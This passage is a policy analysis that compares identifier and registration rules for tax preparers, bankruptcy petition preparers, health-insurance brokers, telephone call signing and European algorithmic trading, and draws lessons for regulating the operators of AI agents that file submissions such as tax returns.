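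Auditors changed the tax on the average Oregon return by about $250 less than on the average return elsewhere. Across the state's 1.56 million filers, that comes to more than $390 million in extra federal tax. GAO put the total cost of the Oregon programme at about $6 million a year, including the time preparers spent studying. The IRS generally expects about $4 in revenue for each dollar it spends on enforcement, and Oregon's programme would match that if it were responsible for about 6% of the $390 million.

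It is hard to say whether it was responsible for even 6%. GAO had no data from before either state began regulating, and could not check whether Oregon had more accountants among its preparers. Seven other states, including Iowa, Ohio and Wisconsin, did not regulate preparers, yet their prepared returns were also more accurate than the national average. California's poor result does not prove that courses are useless either, because its returns might have been worse without them.

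Oregon's programme may also have changed who used a preparer. About 49% of Oregon taxpayers paid a preparer, compared with 58% nationally and 64% in California. Licensing may have reduced the supply of preparers and raised their prices, but GAO had no price data to test this. If a rule made AI agents more accurate but too expensive for the designer, she would have to do her return alone, so an evaluation should include returns like hers as well as those filed by agents.

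Neither state used its register to trace errors. California did not require preparers to put their state registration number on a return. Oregon did, but some preparers entered a different number by mistake, so the state could not reliably tell which licensed preparer had completed which returns. If Oregon's rules improved accuracy, they must have done so mainly through training, exams, supervision and the threat of losing a licence. By contrast, the federal system since *Loving* has required preparers to put a number on each return but not to pass a competence test.

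Later audits also suggest that a PTIN is not enough. GAO analysed audits for tax years 2009 to 2011 and found that preparers without credentials made more errors on refundable credits than other types of preparer, volunteers in IRS programmes, or people who did their own returns. Taxpayers filed some of these returns after the PTIN became compulsory. The volunteers are unpaid and must complete training and follow IRS standards, but they also tend to have simpler cases. GAO's comparison does not show how the same client's return would have turned out with a different preparer.

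For AI agents, the nearest equivalent of Oregon's exam is the test with fictional taxpayers. It also removes the problem of different preparers attracting different clients. A tax authority could require a random selection of operators to pass the test before they file, then compare later audits of their real returns with audits of other operators' returns. If every operator already attached an identifier, this would separate the effect of requiring the test from the effect of identification.

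### Signing before or after

Some supporters of signatures hope that signing will make people more honest. In 2012, five researchers, including Lisa Shu, Nina Mazar and Dan Ariely, seemed to show that people gave more honest answers if they signed a promise of honesty at the top of a form instead of at the bottom. In their largest experiment, customers of a car insurance company reported how far they had driven, which could affect what they paid. Those who signed first reported driving about 10% further.

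Several government agencies moved the signature on their forms as a result. The change cost almost nothing, which made it attractive to tax authorities.

In 2020, the original researchers and two colleagues published six new experiments with almost 5,800 participants in total, including a 1,235-person repeat of one of the original laboratory studies. Signing first had no effect on honesty. In 2021, the blog Data Colada showed that somebody had fabricated data in the insurance experiment. The reported mileages were spread almost evenly between zero and 50,000, whereas real drivers cluster around the middle and few drive very long distances. The journal retracted the 2012 paper the following month.

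The failed replication tested where on a form people should sign. Everyone in the comparison signed somewhere, so it does not show that signatures are useless. The signers were also reporting their own facts, not answering for work done for somebody else. Still, the result gives drafters no reason to expect that moving an operator's name to the top of the return will make the operator's agent more accurate.

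## What happened when other intermediaries had to identify themselves

The tax evidence cannot show what an identifier achieves on its own, but governments have also required identifiers from other intermediaries. American law requires them from bankruptcy petition preparers, health-insurance brokers and telephone companies, and European law requires them from firms that trade securities by algorithm. The four regimes differ in who checks the identifier and in whether they check it before or after anyone acts on the submission.

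### Bankruptcy petition preparers

People who cannot afford a lawyer sometimes pay a petition preparer to fill in their bankruptcy forms. Under the U.S. Code's *Penalty for persons who negligently or fraudulently prepare bankruptcy petitions*, the preparer must sign each document and add a name, address and Social Security number. A company that prepares petitions must have an officer or another responsible person sign and give these details. A rule for AI agents could copy this provision for companies, which would avoid the problem that only individuals can hold a PTIN.

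The statute also forbids preparers from giving legal advice, such as whether to file or how to classify the debtor's property. Tax law exempts people who only type, but bankruptcy preparers must sign even though the law lets them do little more than that. An AI agent that decided how to classify a debtor's property would break the ban even if its operator signed every page.

The Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, applied this law to software in *Frankfort Digital Services v. Kistler* (2007). The case concerned a website that charged $219 for access to a program that completed bankruptcy petitions. The program determined which property the debtor could claim to keep and where information belonged on the forms. The court held that the company behind it was a petition preparer and had practised law without a licence. In 1985, the IRS had found that a software company was a tax return preparer,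 but excused it from signing.

The trustee handling the bankruptcy discovered the website's role after noticing errors and questioning the debtor. Every bankruptcy case includes a meeting where the debtor testifies under oath, so trustees can routinely ask who prepared the forms. The IRS has no such meeting with most taxpayers.

Some preparers still leave their names off petitions for years. The preparer in *In re Carol M. Turner* (U.S. Bankruptcy Court, Southern District of New York, 2025) was James Fitzpatrick, whose company bought homes from people facing foreclosure. Filing a bankruptcy petition automatically halts a foreclosure, so he helped the owners file one and handed in the forms himself at the court clerk's window. Between August 2023 and April 2025, he and his company filed at least 22 petitions without identifying themselves.

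Fitzpatrick argued that the homeowners had completed the forms and paid him nothing. The court found that he had advised them on which forms to complete, and that the prospect of profit from their homes counted as compensation. A court would probably reach the same conclusion about an operator that offered a free bankruptcy agent to win customers for another service.

The court found 26 violations in two of the cases. It fined Fitzpatrick and his company the maximum of $500 per violation, then tripled the total to $39,000 because they had hidden their identity. That is $19,500 per case, or 150 times the $130 that a ghost tax preparer owes for a return with no signature or identifying number. But officials sought fines in only two of the 22 cases, so the average across all 22 was under $1,800.

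The fines also came too late to stop the abuse. Fitzpatrick filed one homeowner's petition the day before her house was due for auction. The court eventually dismissed 21 of the 22 cases, but even a petition that lasts a few weeks can delay a sale.

The U.S. Trustee Program, the part of the Justice Department that polices bankruptcy, gives national figures in its *Annual Report of Significant Accomplishments, FY 2025* (2026). The Program opened 342 inquiries into petition preparers that year and took 67 enforcement actions, with a 98.3% success rate. Its districts received 527,886 bankruptcy filings, or about 7,900 for each action. The success rate suggests that the Program chooses strong cases, but it doesn't show how many hidden preparers escape. The Program also lost about a quarter of its staff during the year.

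Courts can also ban preparers. The American Bankruptcy Institute summarises a Wisconsin case in which the court barred a preparer for leaving her name and address off several petitions. In Texas, two preparers' conduct caused a homeowner to lose a house of more than 20 years to foreclosure. The preparers agreed to a permanent injunction and paid the homeowner almost $95,000, according to Legal Newsline's *U.S. Trustee Program secures judgment against deceptive bankruptcy petition preparers*.

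A ban is hard to enforce against someone who does not sign. In Georgia, four people were connected to successive petitions with a dead person's forged signature, and each petition stopped a foreclosure sale. The court then ordered the four not to present any petition unless they were the debtor or the debtor's lawyer. A clerk could enforce that order if one of the four appeared in person, but not if they sent somebody else.

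### Health-insurance brokers

Americans in most states can buy subsidised health insurance through a federal marketplace run by the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS). Brokers (here including insurance agents) help them for free and receive commission from the insurers. According to ASPE, a policy office in the US health department, brokers earn $5 to $30 a month for each person they enrol. At $20 a month, a broker who enrolled 1,000 people would earn $240,000 a year. Brokers handled 78% of active plan selections by 2024, up from 55% in 2021.

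Each application can carry a broker's National Producer Number, which is a licence number. GAO's *Health Insurance Marketplaces* (2026) reports that, according to CMS officials, the number was included so that insurers could pay commissions. A broker who left it off would therefore risk not being paid, and CMS (2025) warns that insurers may also refuse to pay brokers who enter the wrong number. The risk of losing a commission is a much stronger reason to identify oneself than a $65 tax penalty. However, the number may belong to the broker's firm, so it does not always identify the person who did the work.

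CMS checks every week that registered brokers still hold a valid licence. But brokers could enrol somebody, or switch them to another plan, by ticking a box to say the person had agreed. Any of about 96,000 registered brokers could also look up a customer's record with only a name and date of birth. Dishonest brokers did not need to hide their identity, because CMS did not check whether customers had consented.

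People often discovered the fraud late. Many paid no premium because the subsidy covered it, and learned that they had insurance only when the IRS wrote to them about the subsidy. Others found out at the doctor's that they had a different plan. GAO gives the number of consumer complaints that CMS confirmed:

| | Unauthorised enrolments | Unauthorised plan switches |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 48,787 | 17,761 |
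| 2024 | about 170,000 | 87,544 |
| 2025 | about 271,000 | 29,083 |

The 2024 enrolment figure is approximate because GAO's published table is missing a digit. CMS (2024) reported higher numbers for January to August 2024 alone, with 183,553 complaints about enrolments and 90,863 about switches, but it counted every complaint it received. Neither count includes people who never noticed that they had been enrolled or switched. GAO estimated from its own analysis that at least 160,000 applications for 2024 had likely unauthorised changes.

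On 19 July 2024, CMS began blocking brokers from changing an enrolment unless they were already associated with it. A new broker had to hold a three-way call with the customer and the marketplace's call centre, or let the customer make the change. By October, changes to the broker who received the commission had fallen by nearly 90%, and plan changes involving brokers by nearly 70%.

Complaints about unauthorised switches had fallen by only about 30%. Some of the remaining complaints probably concerned switches made before July. The block may also have deterred many honest brokers and customers, whose switches would not have led to complaints anyway.

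The longer record is mixed. Confirmed complaints about switches fell by two thirds from 2024 to 2025, but those about enrolments rose by more than half. The July block did not cover new applications. In October 2024, CMS also began blocking brokers' new applications that lacked a verifiable Social Security number or immigration document, but a broker who had someone's real number could still submit one. Dishonest brokers may have moved from switching people to enrolling them, although some of the 2025 complaints may concern enrolments from 2024.

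The fall in switches may also be smaller than it looks. ASPE says CMS identified 200,000 unauthorised switches in 2025, nearly seven times the number of confirmed complaints. Some of those switches may have happened earlier, or many customers may not have complained.

CMS suspended 850 brokers between June and October 2024 on suspicion of fraud or abuse, then reinstated them the following spring. The head of CMS's marketplace office said the reinstatements were necessary to protect the brokers' right to due process, but at least one state regulator objected, according to Lotven (2025), in *Regulator Presses CCIIO On Broker Reinstatements*.

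Some brokers had returned much sooner. NABIP's *Marketplace Mismanagement*, a paper from a brokers' trade association, lists 678 terminations from June to September 2024 and 491 reinstatements, or 72%. NABIP calls the terminations wrongful and blames call centres and private firms for most of the abuse. A reinstatement does not prove that a broker was innocent, since CMS's only mistake may have been procedural. An authority that wants to suspend an AI operator quickly should therefore set out in advance what evidence it needs and how the operator can appeal.

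GAO also tested the marketplace with 24 fictitious applicants for 2024 and 2025 and obtained subsidised plans for 23 of them, according to the Washington Examiner's *Watchdog signed up for fraudulent Obamacare plans with ease*. Of the 20 applicants for 2025, 18 still had coverage that September, according to Roll Call's *ACA marketplace allowed fake enrollees, possible fraud, GAO says* (2025). GAO warns in *Patient Protection And Affordable Care Act* (2025) that these results do not show how common fraud is among real customers.

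In two of the tests, brokers submitted applications with invalid Social Security numbers, and the three-way call did not stop the applications. The call centre checks a customer's identity using details such as name, address and date of birth, which a dishonest broker may already have. CMS officials told GAO that people had posed as customers on these calls.

In the marketplaces run by California, Georgia and New Mexico, a broker cannot act for a new customer until the customer supplies a one-time passcode from their own phone or email, although California also accepts a three-way call. Officials from two of the three states told GAO that unauthorised enrolments and switches were not a significant problem there. CMS officials said the states' controls may explain this, but GAO gives no complaint figures for these states and notes that they may differ from other states in more than their controls.

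CMS is adding a similar check in 2026. InsuranceNewsNet's *CMS tells agents to prepare for ACA open enrollment* reports that customers must prove their identity this enrolment season, and that CMS is moving towards explicitly linking each application to an authorised broker. It is too early to judge the results.

*CMS freezes new ACA broker registrations for 2027, culls ‘unauthorized’ enrollees* (Hughes, 2026) reports that in September 2026 CMS also ended coverage for more than 760,000 people whose enrolment it considered unauthorised, and stopped registering new brokers. The freeze has led to a lawsuit, according to Marketplace's *Lawsuit challenges freeze on new health insurance brokers ahead of open enrollment* (2026). The freeze may keep out some dishonest newcomers, but it does nothing about brokers who are already registered, and it gives honest newcomers no way to qualify.

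### Signed caller identity

A caller can easily make a false number appear on somebody's phone. Congress responded in 2019 with a law that led the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) to require a standard called STIR/SHAKEN. Large telephone companies had to adopt it in the internet-based parts of their networks by 30 June 2021.

The caller's telephone company signs the call, much as an operator might sign a tax return. It chooses one of three levels:

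- Level A means that the company knows the customer and that the customer may use the number.
- Level B means that it knows the customer but has not confirmed their right to the number.
- Level C means only that it knows where the call entered its network.

The recipient's telephone company can check the signature before the phone rings. Counts by TransNexus, which sells software for signing calls, suggest that well under half of calls arrived with a signature in 2024. Older networks cannot carry the signature, so legitimate calls can lose it. For that reason, a telephone company cannot block every unsigned call, just as the IRS cannot reject every return with a blank preparer section.

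TransNexus also found signatures on many suspected robocalls. In one well-known case, in January 2024, New Hampshire voters received calls that used an AI imitation of President Biden's voice and displayed a local political figure's number. Lingo Telecom had signed the calls at level A, vouching for the caller's right to use the number without properly checking it. The caller had no such right, and Lingo later paid $1 million to settle with the FCC.

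Investigators can also trace a call without a signature. An industry group asks the company that delivered the call where it came from, then asks each earlier company in turn until it reaches the source. A signature can shorten this search by identifying the company that signed the call.

Tracing calls has worked best when telephone companies then refused to carry them. One operation made more than 5 billion robocalls about car warranties in three months of 2021. The FCC told American telephone companies to stop carrying its calls in July 2022, and later reported that car-warranty robocalls had fallen by 99%. The FCC did not impose its fine of nearly $300 million until August 2023, so the fine cannot explain the earlier drop.

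The total number of robocalls has hardly changed. YouMail, a company that blocks them, estimated about 50 billion in the United States in 2021 and nearly 53 billion in 2024. These totals include lawful calls such as appointment reminders, so they measure fraud only roughly, but they are little evidence that signatures alone reduced it.

### Algorithm codes in European trading

The closest existing rules to an identifier for AI agents are European Union regulations on securities trading, in force since January 2018 under a law called MiFID II. For each order, the trading venue must record the person or algorithm that made the investment decision, the person or algorithm responsible for carrying it out, and the firm that sent the order.

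Suppose a fund manager decides to buy 10,000 shares, and an algorithm splits the purchase into 200 orders. The record would give the manager's identification number for the decision and the algorithm's code for the execution. A similar record of the freelance designer's tax return could show that she reported working from home and that her agent decided how much rent to deduct.

The firm chooses a code for each algorithm, must use it wherever that algorithm trades, and must never give it to another. If several people or algorithms contributed to a decision, the firm applies criteria set in advance to determine which was primarily responsible. This keeps the record simple but may leave out somebody who influenced the result. Traders can also send a venue a short code instead of personal details and supply the full identity separately, which protects their privacy while the order passes through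 the market.

Regulators use these records to look for market manipulation. If an algorithm repeatedly places and cancels large orders, for example, its identifying code helps investigators group those orders and separate them from the firm's other trading. Published penalties rarely reveal whether the code led investigators to the case, so it is hard to tell how much it helps beyond knowing the firm's name.

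Regulators' computers can reject a trade report if the firm's identifier is invalid. They can check the format of an algorithm's code, but not whether the firm entered the right one, because each firm makes up its own codes. Britain kept much the same rules after leaving the EU, and in 2025 its regulator fined the broker Sigma for filing more than 900,000 incomplete or inaccurate trade reports over five years. Not all the errors involved algorithms, but they show that compulsory records can stay wrong for years.

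A code also does not stop a bad order. In May 2022, a Citigroup trader in London meant to sell $58 million of shares but entered an order to sell $444 billion. The bank's controls blocked $255 billion of it, and the rest went to a trading algorithm, which sold $1.4 billion before the trader cancelled the order. British regulators later fined the bank £61.6 million. The records could help explain the sale afterwards, but only stricter limits could have prevented it.

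### Checks before and after acceptance

| | Check before acting | How people got round it | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bankruptcy preparers | none that reveals a hidden preparer | left their names off | large fines in a few cases |
| Insurance brokers | licence, and since 2024 some checks of consent | used customers' details or posed as them | fewer complaints about switches, more about enrolments |
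| Telephone companies | signature, where one arrives | obtained signatures for false numbers, or called unsigned | tracing works, but robocalls remain common |
| Algorithmic traders | firm's own limits and the venue's controls | little public evidence | useful records of uncertain accuracy |

The broker figures are the best evidence that a check before acceptance matters more than the identifier. Applications carried brokers' numbers before and after July 2024, when CMS began blocking unfamiliar brokers. The numbers did not prevent a surge in unauthorised switches, but changes to commissions fell by nearly 90% after the block. Investigators also knew where the car-warranty calls came from before the calls fell, which happened after telephone companies refused to carry them.

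The timing matters because some submissions take effect immediately. A bankruptcy petition stops a foreclosure as soon as the clerk accepts it, and a broker can start earning commission long before the customer complains. The money from a tax refund may be gone by the time the IRS examines the return.

But several results do not fit this explanation. GAO's fictitious applicants passed checks before the marketplace approved them, and the New Hampshire calls had valid signatures. Both checks relied on details that a dishonest party could supply, or on somebody's assurance. A passcode is better evidence because it comes from the customer, but a dishonest broker could still persuade the customer to read it out.

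A passcode also has to reach the right person. GAO found that some applications listed a phone number or email address that appeared to belong to a broker. When somebody changes a customer's contact details, CMS sends its notice only to the new address. A tax authority that wants the designer to confirm her agent's operator should therefore use contact details it already has, not those on the new return.

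A check at the filing window would not have been enough for the bankruptcy court either, because a petition with no preparer's name looks the same whether the debtor completed it alone or had hidden help. The clerk could have asked Fitzpatrick why he was filing for somebody else, but rejecting every suspicious petition could cause an honest person to lose their home.

Tying payment to an identifier can also get intermediaries to use it correctly without much checking. Brokers had to enter the right number to receive their commission, whereas petition preparers and ghost tax preparers collect their money from the customer and lose nothing by staying anonymous. A government could give the operators of AI agents the same incentive by letting them collect their fee only after the receiving body has recorded the operator's identifier. But this would also reward operators for sending more submissions,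 as commissions did for brokers.

European trading is a different kind of exception, because regulators do much of their work after the trade. They can wait because they have already licensed the firms, which usually have money to pay a fine and a business to lose. The IRS letters to tax preparers also seem to have improved some returns without any new check before filing. Later checks may be enough for a large, registered AI operator that makes an occasional mistake, but they would do little to deter a small one that expects to close before it is checked.
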